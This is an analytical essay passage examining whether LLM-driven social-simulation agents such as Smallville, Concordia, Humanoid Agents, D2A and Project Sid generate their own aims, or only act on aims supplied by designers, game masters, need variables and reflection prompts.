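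A designer may want a scene in which sixty people applaud. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three purposes for such systems, adapting an older classification of role-playing games. A "Dramatist" wants a good story, a "Simulationist" wants to model real social processes, and an "Evaluationist" wants to compare AI systems fairly. In all three cases, the game master generates "all parts of the story not directly determined by the voluntary actions" of the characters.

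For drama, the designer can turn the game master into a "narrative director". It might make one character the protagonist and another the antagonist, and tell only the antagonist in advance about events in the third act. An antagonist that seems to plan brilliantly in such a story is acting on what it was told. The director may also choose outcomes because they make a satisfying story, as Ruth's meeting would, rather than because they follow from a consistent procedure.

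A simulation needs the reverse, which the older classification calls a "little pocket universe without fudging". If the researcher wants to know whether people in a town like Ruth's would organize, the game master is fudging when it supplies the sixty residents. Vezhnevets and colleagues say that one scenario can't serve all three purposes equally well, so its designer has to choose a main one. But even a game master set up for simulation still completes text, and in its training text a meeting to save a library may well draw a crowd.

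The 2024 Concordia Contest is an example of the evaluationist purpose. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on 25 teams that submitted agents for five kinds of situation, including haggling, choosing a pub with friends and deciding whether to strike. Every agent ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and the teams could change only the program around it. The final tests used variations of the situations that the teams hadn't seen. The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, and persuasion was among the agents' weakest skills.

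A game master turned the agents' attempts into events, and a scorer based on a language model assigned points to those events. The score of 0.426 therefore measures the agent, the game master and the scorer together. Comparisons between teams are more reliable because every team had the same game master and scorer, so a consistent difference between two entries probably comes from the teams' code. The game master could still favour one style of attempt, for instance by giving better results to agents that describe their actions vividly.

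The contest tested cooperation more than initiative. In the strike scenario, the designers supplied the wage dispute, the boss, a labour organizer and the option of striking, so a worker who walked out chose to strike but didn't come up with the idea.

### Ledgers, fixed rules and logs

Concordia's designers can limit what the narrator invents. The basic tool is the grounded variable, a quantity such as money or votes that the program tracks outside the story. If hiring the hall costs 50 coins and Ruth has 20, the game master can refuse the booking and tell her her action was invalid. Tracking money also lets a researcher connect each change in Ruth's balance to a particular event.

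A ledger covers only what the designer thought to track, which rarely includes applause. It also doesn't stop the narrator from inventing convenient events. If the narrator writes that a stranger donated 30 coins, Ruth gets her hall, and the ledger may record the gift correctly.

According to the 2025 paper, a designer can let the game master write whatever the model comes up with, hold it close to hard-coded limits, or choose anything in between. In one of the 2023 examples, Alice has to arrange a meeting with Bob using a calendar app on her simulated phone. The model translates her sentence into a call to one of the app's functions, with details such as who is invited, and ordinary code carries it out. Anyone can then check the calendar to see which meeting she arranged and with whom. If the phone existed only in the narration, the game master could report that she had sent an invitation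 when Bob had received nothing. The example doesn't show initiative, though, because the designers gave Alice the goal.

Logs help identify who introduced an idea. Concordia can store the state of an agent's components, such as its identity, plan and recent observations, along with each action. Vezhnevets and colleagues propose that a human auditor ask whether the action was reasonable given that state. If it wasn't, the fault lies with the model; otherwise, the auditor looks for the cause in the components.

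An audit of Ruth's letters to the councillors would start with her identity component, which describes her as the leader of the campaign and so makes writing letters reasonable. That description drew on a memory of the meeting, which came from an event statement. The attempt that preceded the statement includes nothing about leading, so the leadership came from the game master. This audit works only if the log keeps attempts and events separate, since a polished summary would merge them. Even a full log shows which call produced a sentence but not why the network produced it.

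According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Google DeepMind Releases Concordia Library v2.0*, the newer version supports checkpointing, so researchers could restart from a saved point and regenerate the turn, as they might regenerate Isabella's guess about Sam's announcement. If the same six words from Ruth fill the hall in some versions and leave it empty in others, the turnout reflects chance in the game master's narration and nothing about Ruth. Researchers could then ask Ruth twenty times what she does next, with the library in the premise and without it. How often she calls a meeting when the premise doesn't mention the library would be a fair measure of her own initiative.

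### Can a world do without a narrator?

Critics of narrated simulations can point out that the narrator may prompt an agent's attempts as well as inflate them. If the game master tells Ruth that a neighbour has asked why nobody is doing anything about the library, her decision to call a meeting is partly a response to the game master. Politeness training may make the inflation worse. Smallville's agents agreed to almost everything, and a game master running on a similar model may be just as reluctant to let an attempt fail.

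But something has to settle outcomes in any simulated world. Without a game master, programmers have to write the consequences of each action in advance, and agents can do only what the programmers foresaw. Regmi and colleagues' town in Nepal offered its agents 19 actions. An agent in such a world can't found a choir unless someone has written code for it or the choir exists only in conversation. Narration lets agents try things that nobody planned for, which is where self-initiated activity would have to appear.

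Real organizers don't create their own audiences either. We credit someone with taking the initiative when they call a public meeting, even if nobody comes. By that standard, Ruth took the initiative when she made the attempt, and the crowd the narrator added doesn't change that.

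## The view that agents need built-in needs and emotions to start things

Concordia's agents act when the game master asks them to, and Smallville's act when the next item on their schedule comes up. Some designers think that neither kind can start anything on its own. In their view, memory and planning organize behaviour, but nothing changes inside a waiting agent that would make it act. They therefore give agents numerical levels of hunger, tiredness or loneliness, which worsen on their own until the program responds.

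The idea is older than language-model agents. Characters in The Sims, the game whose look Smallville copied, have needs that run down during the day. *Learning to Simulate Daily Activities via Modeling Dynamic Human Needs* (2023) generated people's routines from needs, which it calls the "intrinsic drives of activities", and did not use language-model agents. Altera's *Project Sid* (2024), a set of experiments with agents in Minecraft, lists the lack of "robust innate drives" among its limitations.

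### Humanoid Agents

Wang, Chiu and Chiu (2023), in *Humanoid Agents*, kept Smallville's planner and added needs, emotions and relationships that change during the day. Drawing on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between slow, deliberate thinking and fast, intuitive reactions, they argue that Smallville's agents rely too much on slow thinking and too little on fast reactions. An agent may plan to go to bed at midnight, for example, but it can't get tired and take a nap at 3 p.m.

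The program gives each agent five needs (fullness, fun, health, social contact and energy), scored from 0 for unmet to 10 for fully satisfied. Each agent also has one of seven emotions, normally "neutral", and a closeness score from 0 to 30 for each acquaintance. After a conversation, the program prompts the model to judge whether the agent enjoyed it, and raises or lowers closeness by one accordingly.

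Every 15 minutes the agent carries out an activity, and the program prompts the model to judge whether it involved, for instance, "eating food". If it did, fullness rises by one. If not, fullness has a fixed chance of falling by one. When a need drops to 3 or below, the program turns the number into words: "slightly hungry" at 3, "hungry" at 2, "very hungry" at 1 and "extremely hungry" at 0. It then prompts the model with these words and the rest of the day's plan to judge whether and how the plan should change. If the model suggests a change, another call rewrites the plan. An emotion other than neutral sets off the same procedure.

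The model therefore receives a phrase about hunger, not the number. The agent's response still depends on how the model predicts a hungry person would act.

### Eddy skips his meals

Wang and colleagues took John and Eddy Lin from Smallville and simulated days from 6 a.m. to midnight. In this example, Eddy eats nothing and follows his Smallville timetable, composing from 1:00 to 5:00. The fast is invented, but the starting level, average rate and threshold come from the paper.

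Eddy's fullness starts at 5 and falls by one every five hours on average. It reaches 4 at 11 a.m. and 3 at 4 p.m., when a prompt first describes him as slightly hungry. The model might then have him eat a snack at his desk. The snack raises his fullness to 4, and his prompts no longer describe him as slightly hungry.

In the original Smallville schedule, Eddy had a light snack at exactly 4:00, although the simulation had no hunger variable. An observer could not tell that snack from one prompted by hunger. The variable matters when the day departs from the plan, because if Eddy misses lunch he will get hungry, whatever his schedule says. It would not have stopped Klaus from eating lunch three times, since the program reports fullness only when it is low.

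The table gives the settings for all five needs. The fourth column is calculated from the average rates and assumes the agent does nothing to meet the need. The last column comes from an experiment in which Wang and colleagues started agents with one need at zero and measured how much more time they spent on it over a day.

| Need | Starting level | Average fall in five hours | Reaches 3 if never met | Change in time spent when the need starts at zero |
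|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 5 | 1 | 4 p.m. | +156% |
| Energy | 10 | 5 | 1 p.m. | +56% |
| Fullness | 5 | 1 | 4 p.m. | +35% |
| Social contact | 5 | 4 | 8:30 a.m. | +12% |
| Fun | 5 | 4 | 8:30 a.m. | −9% |

With these settings, an agent that speaks to nobody is lonely by half past eight in the morning, while one that eats nothing isn't hungry until the afternoon. Most people would get hungry before they got lonely. Wang and colleagues say they set the rates according to how quickly agents meet each need through their activities, so that needs "can adequately influence agent behavior". Agents spent much of the day with others, so their social score had to fall quickly to have any effect.

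### What the variables changed

The agents did respond to low needs, at least the bodily ones, by looking for medical help, resting or finding something to eat. The averages cover eight characters, two from Smallville and six from the television comedies *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory*, and responses varied widely among them. When they started the day starving, Sheldon Cooper spent 112% more time eating, but Rachel Green spent 45% less.

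Low fun and low social contact had little effect. Wang and colleagues explain that the agents already spent 11 of their 18 waking hours on things they enjoyed and almost nine in company, so their ordinary activities soon made up any shortage. The model may have overestimated that enjoyment. When three volunteers labelled a day of the Lins' activities, they counted 10.4% of them as fun, whereas the model counted 44.4%. For health the figures were 4.9% and 34%, partly because the model classified John's work with other people's medicines as good for his own health. These errors also make the 156% figure for health less reliable, if the same kind of judgement decided which hours counted.

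Emotions were even shorter-lived. An agent that woke up sad could be neutral again after washing, so Wang and colleagues had to hold one emotion fixed all day to measure any effect. Agents kept angry carried out 15 more quarter-hour activities that expressed anger, such as going for a run, while sad and frightened agents each carried out ten more that expressed their own emotion. In a normal run, emotions this brief are unlikely to keep an agent working on a project until the next day.

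Closeness affected conversation more than activity. The Lins exchanged 5.4 turns per conversation when the program set them as distant, 7.25 when they were rather close, and 6.0 when they were very close.

### Choosing by desire

Humanoid Agents still plan the whole day first and let needs interrupt the plan. *Simulating Human-like Daily Activities with Desire-driven Autonomy* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead describes agents that choose each activity based on their desires. The system, D2A, runs in Concordia and tracks eleven desires, from bodily needs such as hunger to social contact and personal fulfilment.

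The values fall over time, partly at random. Each character also has an expected level for every desire, which depends on its traits, so a sociable character might be dissatisfied with an amount of company that suits a shy one. At each step, without being given a task, the model proposes several activities, estimates how each would affect the agent's desires, and selects the one that suits them best.

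The researchers compared D2A with three other designs. ReAct alternates reasoning and action, BabyAGI breaks a task into smaller tasks, and LLMob generates people's daily movements from their habits and motives. The researchers measured how likely the resulting activities were as human behaviour and how dissatisfied the agents remained. They report that D2A's activities were more human-like than the others'. The likelihood measure is the better test, because D2A's selection step is designed to reduce dissatisfaction, so D2A should have an advantage on the other measure.

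Adding a planner to D2A made its results slightly worse, which counts against the view that believable days depend on a schedule. The result is less relevant to aims that an agent must keep for several days, such as Klaus's aim of writing a paper, because D2A was tested on ordinary daily activities.

D2A's random decay also complicates any claim about initiative. If an agent phones a friend at ten in one run and at noon in another, the difference may come from the random number that lowered its social score. Since D2A runs in Concordia, the game master may also have supplied the friend's pleasure at the call.

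### Needs in a simulated city

*AgentSociety* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) applied the same view to a simulation of more than 10,000 agents and about five million interactions. Each agent has a fairly stable profile and a changing status, including emotions, money and relationships. The design draws on Maslow's hierarchy of needs, the theory that people attend to food and safety before friendship and esteem. Piao and colleagues contrast this design with simulations that rely on the model's own memory, planning and reasoning to produce plausible behaviour. In their view, an unmodified language model largely lacks the link between psychological states and behaviour.

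They compared the results with real-world findings on political polarization, inflammatory messages, universal basic income, hurricanes and urban sustainability, and report that the simulation reproduced them. These comparisons test the whole system, so a good match on how people move during a hurricane doesn't show that the agents' needs produced the movement. The simulation also included a detailed city, an economy and interactions among the agents.

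In a survey of earlier simulators, Piao and colleagues credit Smallville and D2A with activities such as "organizing a party without external prompts". This is wrong for Smallville, because Park and colleagues gave the agent Isabella the intention to hold her party.

A partly overlapping team tested the contribution of needs more directly. Yan, Piao and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Generative Social Agents via Theory-Informed Workflow Design*, treat a need as a pressure that builds up, so high values are bad, unlike in Humanoid Agents. For hunger and fatigue the rule is:

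need now = the smaller of (maximum) and (previous need + natural increase − amount satisfied by the last action)

To use invented numbers, a hunger level of 7 that grows by 1 per step becomes 8 if the agent keeps working, or 3 if it has just eaten a meal worth 5. Needs such as safety and belonging have no fixed growth rate, so the model estimates how much an event, such as criticism from a group, changes the need, based on the agent's profile and past experience. The model therefore determines much of the strength of a need that the designer chose.

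Once a need becomes active, the model proposes several actions and scores each on the agent's attitude toward it, social approval and feasibility. The program multiplies each score by a weight, adds the results and selects the action with the highest total. The scores below are invented examples for a lonely agent.

| Action | Attitude | Approval | Feasibility | Total, equal weights | Total, attitude counted three times |
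|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message a friend | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Sit in a cafe | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Start a weekly supper club | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 3.5 |

With equal weights, the lonely agent sends a message. If attitude counts three times as much, the same agent, no lonelier than before, founds a supper club. Starting something new is usually harder than doing something familiar, so a rule that favors feasible actions tends to discourage agents from starting things. Changing the weights can make them look ambitious.

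To test whether the built-in needs matter, Yan and colleagues compared full agents with agents lacking the motivation module, using the movements of 159 people in Beijing over seven days. According to their abstract, removing any one of the three modules (motivation, planning or learning) increased errors by a factor of 1.5 to 3.2. Their introduction gives a factor of up to ten for one measure of movement when the motivation module is removed. The two figures probably describe different averages or measures, but in both cases the agents did better with the needs. The errors measure how closely the agents' movements resemble real ones, and an agent can move realistically without thinking of anything new to do.

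Later designs add more states of this kind. *Emotional Cognitive Modeling Framework with Desire-Driven Objective Optimization for LLM-empowered Agent* (2025) argues that emotion has to be part of the decision-making module, because fine-tuning can't follow an agent's changing feelings and a single prompt produces errors. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) describes recent systems that check an agent's values with a verifier trained on human data, or that weigh the agent's interests against those of other agents. It groups desire-driven agents with those driven by plans and events, because all produce goal-directed behaviour. This grouping seems right, since a hunger threshold is in effect a standing instruction to keep fullness above 3.

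### When an agent acts and what it is after

No user asked Eddy to eat at four o'clock and no schedule required it, but the designers had supplied the aim. They had decided that agents get hungry, how fast, and at what level it matters, and had written "eating food" into the program as the way to raise fullness. Built-in needs work well for producing activity at moments nobody chose, which a simulation of daily life requires, but this is a weaker achievement than producing an aim nobody supplied.

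Suppose that Eddy's social score drops and he starts a weekly evening where students play one another's compositions. The low score explains why he looked for company that afternoon, but not why he chose music or that format. The music probably comes from his persona description, and the format may come from stories about college in the model's training data. A broad need such as personal fulfilment specifies even less than loneliness does, so more of the agent's particular aim must come from somewhere else.

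Needs are also a poor way to keep a project going, because they are designed to be satisfied. After one pleasant evening, Eddy's social score rises above the threshold and his prompts no longer describe him as lonely. If he holds the event again the following week when he isn't lonely, he does so because of his memory or his plan. A recurring need such as hunger makes an agent eat lunch every day, but the lunches don't build into a project.

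Researchers could test whether a need only affects when agents act or also helps to produce their aims by doubling the rate at which the need falls. If it affects only timing, agents should do the same things sooner and more often. If it also helps to produce aims, new kinds of activity should appear, such as a supper club where there had been only phone calls. The closest experiment so far set needs to zero, and the agents mostly chose the obvious remedy.

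A need variable is not always necessary, either. Isabella bought decorations and Klaus arranged a lunch without one, though the OpenLife agents started little at first. Whether an agent needs something extra to make it start things may depend a good deal on the model and on how often the program gives it a turn.

### Drives that nobody chooses

People don't choose their drives. If a lonely person founds a choir, we give her credit for it without asking where her loneliness came from. It seems unfair to give an agent less credit for having designed needs, when our own needs evolved because they influence what we do.

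This is hard to answer as an argument about credit, but it doesn't change what the activity is evidence of. A biologist who wants to know whether an animal has invented a new way of feeding doesn't count the fact that it feeds. Likewise, a researcher looking for aims that arose in a simulated town has to set aside activity that serves the aims the designers wrote in, such as having a snack, however natural those aims are, and look at what the agents did beyond them, such as the choir.

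Some philosophers would also ask why the agent acts. *Freedom, Desire, and Necessity* argues that people do something autonomously only if they do it for its own sake, and not merely for some further end. Someone who cooks because she loves cooking can meet this condition, but someone who gulps down a sandwich to stop being hungry does not, and neither does an agent that picks an activity because it will raise a score.

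The closest these experiments came to self-initiated activity was in agents that had no problem to fix. When the program in *Humanoid Agents* kept characters happy all day, they did slightly fewer cheerful activities on average. Joey Tribbiani spent more time practising his acting, and Sheldon Cooper spent more time on research. Wang and colleagues suggest that happiness may free agents to pursue longer-term goals. However, the characters came from television series in which Joey was already an actor and Sheldon a researcher.

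## Whether reflection creates new aims or restates old ones

Reflection might give an agent an aim that nobody wrote in because, unlike a built-in need such as hunger, it draws on what has happened to the agent. During reflection, the model is prompted to draw general conclusions that go beyond what the agent has seen, which makes reflection a likely source of new aims.

### How the program produces a reflection

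An agent reflects when the importance ratings of the events it has recently perceived total more than 150, which happened two or three times a day in the run by Park and colleagues. Each reflection takes four steps.

1. The program gives the model the 100 most recent entries in the memory stream and asks for the three "most salient" questions they can answer. Klaus Mueller's entries include reading a book on gentrification, talking to a librarian about his research project, and an unoccupied desk in the library. The model asks, among other things, what topic Klaus is passionate about and what his relationship with Maria Lopez is.
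2. The program uses each question as a retrieval query and collects relevant memories, including earlier reflections.
3. It numbers these memories and prompts the model with "What 5 high-level insights can you infer from the above statements?" The model has to add the numbers of the statements that support each insight.
4. The program stores each insight in the memory stream, with pointers to the memories that the model cited.

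The sum of event ratings triggers a reflection, so eventful hours bring one on sooner. If events are rated 3 on average, about 50 are enough. The model then reads 100 entries, up to half of which it may have already read at the previous reflection. A subject that filled Klaus's morning can therefore prompt questions in both reflections.

### From reading to dedication

Park and colleagues illustrate the result with a tree. Its leaves are observations of what Klaus does. The model combines these into more general statements, ending with the idea that he is highly dedicated to his research. Other examples in the paper show how the wording changes as the statements become more general.

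| Kind of memory | Statement |
|---|---|
| Observation | Klaus Mueller is reading a book on gentrification |
| Reflection | Klaus Mueller enjoys reading a book on gentrification |
| Later reflection | Klaus Mueller is dedicated to his research on gentrification |

The paper identifies the middle statement as an earlier reflection, which the model presumably drew from observations like the one above it. The statements go from describing an activity to describing a pleasure and then a commitment. The observation doesn't mention enjoyment, and many students read books because they have to. But all three statements are about gentrification.

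Klaus probably started the simulation with a memory of his gentrification paper, taken from his persona description. One statement cited as evidence of his dedication is that he is writing a research paper. That statement could be an observation of Klaus at his desk or a phrase the designers wrote before the simulation began, and the citation looks the same either way.

Even the genuine observations may come from the description, like the records of Eddy composing. A sample entry in one of Klaus's plans has him "read and take notes for research paper" for three hours from 9 a.m. The model can later cite this reading as evidence of dedication, although he was only following a schedule. We would want better evidence before calling a person dedicated, for instance that she turned down an invitation so that she could work.

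### Why Klaus picks Maria over Wolfgang

Reflection changes some of the agents' answers. Park and colleagues asked Klaus which acquaintance he would choose to spend an hour with. Using only observations, he chose Wolfgang Schulz, his dormitory neighbour, because they met most often, although only in passing. When he also had reflections, he chose Maria. The model had generated reflections that Klaus was passionate about research, based on his hours of work, and that Maria shared this passion, based on her work in a different field.

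No single observation contained that conclusion, so reflection added something. It also made the information easier to use, because one sentence about a shared interest takes up much less room in a prompt than dozens of records of two people studying. Similarly, Maria didn't know what to give Wolfgang for his birthday without reflections, despite many conversations with him. When she had them, she suggested books or software for mathematical music composition.

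In both cases the interviewer supplied the aim. Klaus had to pick a companion and Maria had to pick a present, and reflection helped them choose. Klaus also gave the same reason for choosing different companions in two interviews, which was the research he was already doing. He preferred Maria because of it in one, and in the other he said he would like to spend time with Ayesha Khan because they had discussed their research projects.

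### Reflection as a kind of summary

Feng, Feng and Qin (2023), in *The Role of Summarization in Generative Agents*, argue that summarizing is the most basic ability these agents need. They describe the three questions as "extreme summarization", since the model reduces a hundred entries to three topics. They compare the insights with the related-work section of a scientific paper, which condenses several documents and cites a source for each claim. They also count the description of the agent at the start of many prompts as a summary.

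Feng and colleagues interpret reflection as summarization, though they ran no experiments. If they are right, the better a model is at summarizing, the less likely it is to introduce a new aim in this step, because a good summary adds nothing to its source. For example, if the model read a hundred entries about a sociology paper and concluded that Klaus wanted to open a bakery, that conclusion would be an error in the summary.

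This view does understate what happened with Maria, because the prompt includes an instruction to "infer", and the model inferred the shared interest. A model could infer a wish in the same way, but neither prompt calls for one. The first calls for questions that the entries can answer and the second for insights that follow from them, and both are about the agent's life so far. The program prompts the model for an agent's future actions only when the agent is planning or reacting.

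A reflection can therefore affect a project only through a later prompt. One way is through the paragraph describing the agent, which according to Park and colleagues includes the agent's main motivations. A stored sentence about Klaus's dedication fits well there, and the next morning's plan starts from that paragraph.

### Restating, strengthening and starting

Reflection could do three different things to an agent's aims, and each would leave different traces in the agent's memory.

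| Outcome | What the records would show | Examples from Smallville |
|---|---|---|
| It restates an aim | The evidence leads back to a description that already contains the aim | Klaus's dedication to his research, most likely |
| It strengthens an aim | After the reflection, the program retrieves the aim more often or the agent spends more time on it | Likely from the design, but nobody measured it |
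| It produces a new aim | The evidence leads back to no description that contains the aim | None |

Reflection strengthens an existing aim because of how the program scores memories. In an invented example, the model rates the observation "Klaus is reading" at 3 and the reflection "Klaus is dedicated to his research" at 7, and the ratings of the memories being compared run from 1 to 9. After rescaling, the observation has an importance of 0.25 and the reflection 0.75. If they are equally recent and equally relevant, the reflection scores half a point more, out of a maximum of three. The observations also stay in the memory stream, so when the program selects memories for the prompt, it can choose from these and a higher-scoring one about research.

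Park and colleagues don't report whether Klaus worked longer hours after reflecting on his dedication, though this would be easy to check. Longer hours would suggest that his assignment had become a passion, which would be a real change even if the designers chose the topic.

The best candidate for a new aim in the printed interviews is Ayesha's "ideas for creative writing workshops", which Klaus praised when the interviewer asked how he would compliment her. Nothing else in the paper mentions workshops. Ayesha may have thought of them during the run, her description may have included an interest in creative writing, or the model may have made them up while looking for something nice to say. The paper doesn't include her description or any conversation in which she told Klaus about workshops. The interests that Klaus seems to have picked up from his neighbours are weaker candidates, since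 the paper doesn't report that he acted on them.

### What happens to a false reflection

Later research on stored reflections is mostly about mistakes. False statements are useful for this question because researchers can be fairly sure the task didn't supply them, so they can track what the memory system does with them.

Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, examined logs of Reflexion, a design from 2023. A Reflexion agent that fails a task writes a note on what went wrong and reads it before trying again. The logs came from gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind Smallville, working through simulated household tasks. Dixit and colleagues measured how often an agent repeated itself:

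repetition rate = reflections that nearly copy an earlier one / all reflections after the first

In 16 of the 50 tasks where the agent had to reflect at least once, the rate was 0.5 or more. None of the 121 reflections in those tasks named the object the agent was supposed to handle. In one task, the agent had to put a cool mug in a coffee machine. All 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave, even though the program showed it the correct task at the start of every attempt.

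The agent's pursuit of the tomato is the closest this research comes to an aim produced by reflection. Nobody had assigned it, and the agent kept it up for 14 attempts because each note made the next more likely. But it was a misunderstanding of an assigned task, and Dixit and colleagues don't trace where the tomato came from. Their test for false notes is also crude, since a sensible note such as "look in the other cupboard" would fail for not mentioning the mug.

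When its memory was wiped before each attempt, the agent solved two of the 16 tasks on the first try. With its notes, it had needed seven attempts for one and eight for the other. It failed the other 14 even without memory, so the notes were not its only problem. A newer model, gpt-4o-mini, named the right object every time, but its repetition rate was still 0.53, compared with 0.64 in the original logs. Better models may make fewer false reflections but still repeat the true ones.

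In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) explain how a mistake can return after someone deletes the reflection that caused it. The stored rule has already influenced what the agent did, and the model later derives a new rule from the program's records of those actions. *KEEPER* (2026) describes a related tendency, in which a wrong claim survives each time the model rewrites the memory that contains it.

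The loop works on aims as well as errors. If someone deleted the sentence about Klaus's dedication, the model could use the records of his reading to write it again at the next reflection.

To weaken the loop, Wang and colleagues built an agent that keeps the raw records, generates advice from them for the task at hand, and then discards the advice. They compared it with agents that stored records, generated rules, or both, on three sets of tasks with three models. It had the highest success rate in eight of the nine comparisons, and storing only records beat storing only rules in seven. These tasks had right answers, such as finding a product in an online shop. Behavior in a simulated town can't be scored that way, but the design would still make a good experiment in Smallville. If Klaus's reflections were deleted after each use and he worked on his paper just as much, the stored reflections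 would have contributed little to his persistence.

### Aims that start from a record of past ones

A more recent experiment gives some reason to think that memory can lead to new aims, though by a different route. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left 13 Claude Opus 4.7 agents alone on a simulated island for 30 hours each, with cubes, a rock and a ring. The agents had no task, but a file described them as naturally curious and easily bored. Whenever they stopped, the program prompted them to continue doing whatever they wanted. Every hour it reset the island and cleared the conversation, so only the agents' own text files carried over.

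In each of 25 consecutive sessions, one agent drew a figure on the ground with the cubes. Each time, it read the list of figures it had already made and chose one that was missing, such as a heart, a butterfly or an hourglass. It added a sailboat as "a nautical companion to the anchor".

The researchers had supplied, or at least encouraged, the agent's taste for novelty, and their instruction to continue required it to do something. But they hadn't mentioned sailboats, and the agent got that idea from the anchor, one of its own earlier drawings. This meets the standard for a new aim better than anything in Smallville, even if each drawing lasted only an hour.

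Neither the memory files nor Smallville's reflection prompts called for goals. One file was for past events, with an explicit instruction not to write plans in it, and the other was for knowledge and techniques. The new aim appeared when the model read the record and had to decide what to do next. By analogy, if reflection ever gives Klaus a new project, the project will probably first appear in a morning plan that the model writes with a reflection in the prompt, so someone reading only the reflections would miss it.

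Cloos and colleagues also tested whether a stored statement affected an agent's behavior. One agent had discovered that throwing the rock hard enough produced more cubes. When the researchers erased every mention of this from its files, the number of towers it built in an hour fell from six to two, while its results on three other tasks didn't change. Researchers could test Klaus's reflections the same way by erasing the ones about dedication, leaving the observations, and comparing his next few plans with and without them.

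### The links that would show a new aim

Smallville already stores part of the necessary evidence. Each reflection points to the memories that the model cited, so a researcher can trace a conclusion back to the observations behind it. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) lists this kind of citation as a way to prevent self-reinforcing errors. Citations are better at showing that a statement has support than at showing where an aim came from, because they stop at observations. A citation to "Klaus is reading", for example, doesn't include the plan that led him to the library or the memories the model used to write that plan.

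If a simulation's record showed that Klaus had started a weekly study evening at the library, to take an invented example, that would be good evidence that the idea was new.

1. A librarian tells Klaus that the reading room is empty in the evenings. (conversation)
2. Maria tells him that she finds it hard to study alone. (conversation)
3. Students at the college would benefit from studying together. (reflection, citing 1 and 2)
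4. Ask the librarian about a weekly study evening. (plan, with 3 in its prompt)
5. Klaus talks to the librarian and invites Maria. (observations, carrying out 4)

To tell whether Klaus's plan for a study evening is a new aim, a researcher would need a log of which memories went into the prompt for the plan. Park and colleagues don't describe their program as recording this. The log would also have to mark which entries the designers wrote. The researcher could then check whether a study evening appears in the descriptions of Klaus, Maria or the librarian, since an aim that is new to Klaus may already be in Maria's description.

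The model writes its own citations, so they also need checking. A researcher could remove the two conversations and run the reflection prompt again. If the model still concluded that students should study together, the idea probably came from its training data about colleges and not from the conversations it cited. If both the conclusion and the planned study evening disappeared, the aim would depend on what had happened to Klaus in the town.

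Ayesha's workshops would take less work to check. The memory behind Klaus's compliment should trace back to a conversation with her, if there was one, and her starting paragraph would show whether the designers had already made her interested in creative writing.

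## Where the occupations in the Minecraft societies came from

The researchers who created Smallville gave its residents jobs before the simulation began. In 2024 the company Altera gave 30 agents the same description, with no job in it, and put them in a village in Minecraft, a video game about gathering materials and making things from them. Within 20 minutes some agents were farming, while others were mining, exploring or standing guard. Because nobody had assigned these occupations, they look like better candidates for self-initiated activity than Isabella's party or Klaus's paper.

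The village was one of several experiments in Project Sid, which ran mainly on GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading general model at the time. The company that ran the project has since changed its name to Fundamental Research Labs, according to Science Focus' *1,000 AIs were left to build their own village*.

### Ten modules and one controller

Smallville's program works through its steps one after another. Altera wanted agents that could talk, move and think at the same time, so that slow planning wouldn't stop an agent from running away from a monster. Its design, called PIANO (Parallel Information Aggregation via Neural Orchestration), runs ten modules in parallel at different speeds. One stores memories, one generates goals, one forms impressions of other agents, and one compares an action's intended result with its actual result. All the modules read and write a shared record called the agent state.

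Modules that run in parallel can contradict one another. In Altera's example, Bob asks Abby for a pickaxe. Her speech module outputs "Sure thing!" while the module that picks her actions sends her exploring, and Bob then tries to mine with a pickaxe he doesn't have. To prevent this, PIANO leaves all high-level decisions to a single module, the Cognitive Controller. The controller receives only selected parts of the agent's state, and the program passes the controller's decisions to the other modules, which makes an agent's words more likely to match its actions.

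Altera points out that this selection lets the designers explicitly control what influences a decision. For example, they can produce very sociable agents by ensuring that social information always reaches the controller. An agent's interest in its neighbours may therefore result partly from the designers' choices.

### Thirty villagers with one description

Each run of the specialization experiment lasted 20 minutes, or one day of game time, and Altera ran three simulations of each kind of village. All 30 agents had the same traits. They were independent and preferred to work alone, and they were expressive and let others know what they were doing. The designers also gave them all the same written community goal, which was to survive together and create an efficient village.

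Every agent started with memories of the same five places: a village square with a market and town hall, a pasture with sheep and pigs, an oak forest, a cave containing coal, iron and diamonds, and some farmable land. The pasture, cave and farmland readily suggest herding, mining and farming. But the agents also became guards, explorers and engineers, which none of the places suggests as directly.

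Every 5 to 10 seconds, the program prompted the model for each agent's subgoal, which Altera calls a social goal. The subgoal influenced the agent's intentions, which the program translated into game actions such as digging or crafting. After the run, GPT-4o read each agent's subgoals in rolling sets of five and inferred a role from each set. In one set labelled "Farmer", the subgoals all say, in almost the same words, that the agent should focus on farming to give the village a stable food supply.

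An occupation in this experiment is a label that a model assigned to an agent afterwards, based on less than a minute of the agent's stated aims. Altera found that most agents kept the same label over time. It also checked the labels against what the agents did in the game. Farmers gathered seeds and prepared land, artists picked flowers, fishers crafted fishing rods and boats, and guards crafted fences.

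This check shows that the agents acted on their subgoals and didn't just state them. It is weaker evidence of how much time they spent acting on them, because Altera rescaled the counts both by role and by action. If the whole village crafted only four fishing rods and fishers made all of them, the chart could show rods as the fishers' speciality just as clearly as if they had made four hundred. Altera also describes the data inconsistently, mentioning three simulations in the text and one in the chart's caption.

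### What the subgoal prompt contains

Altera sets three conditions for specialization like that of human societies. Agents should autonomously choose and change their roles, their roles should show in their behaviour, and the specialization should emerge from interaction and experience "without explicit direction or constraints". The prompt that produced the subgoals, which Altera also published, contains both directions and constraints.

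| Part of the prompt | Same for all 30 agents? | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's name | No | Small |
| Community goal | Yes | Determines what counts as useful work |
| Request for one subgoal that serves the community goal | Yes | Discourages private aims |
| Traits | Yes | Favour working alone and telling others about it |
| Summaries of what other agents are doing | No | Show which work others have taken up |
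| Current subgoal | No | Carries the last choice forward |
| Statement that the agent can't build, and an order not to "choose to be a builder" | Yes | Removes one occupation and treats subgoals as occupations |
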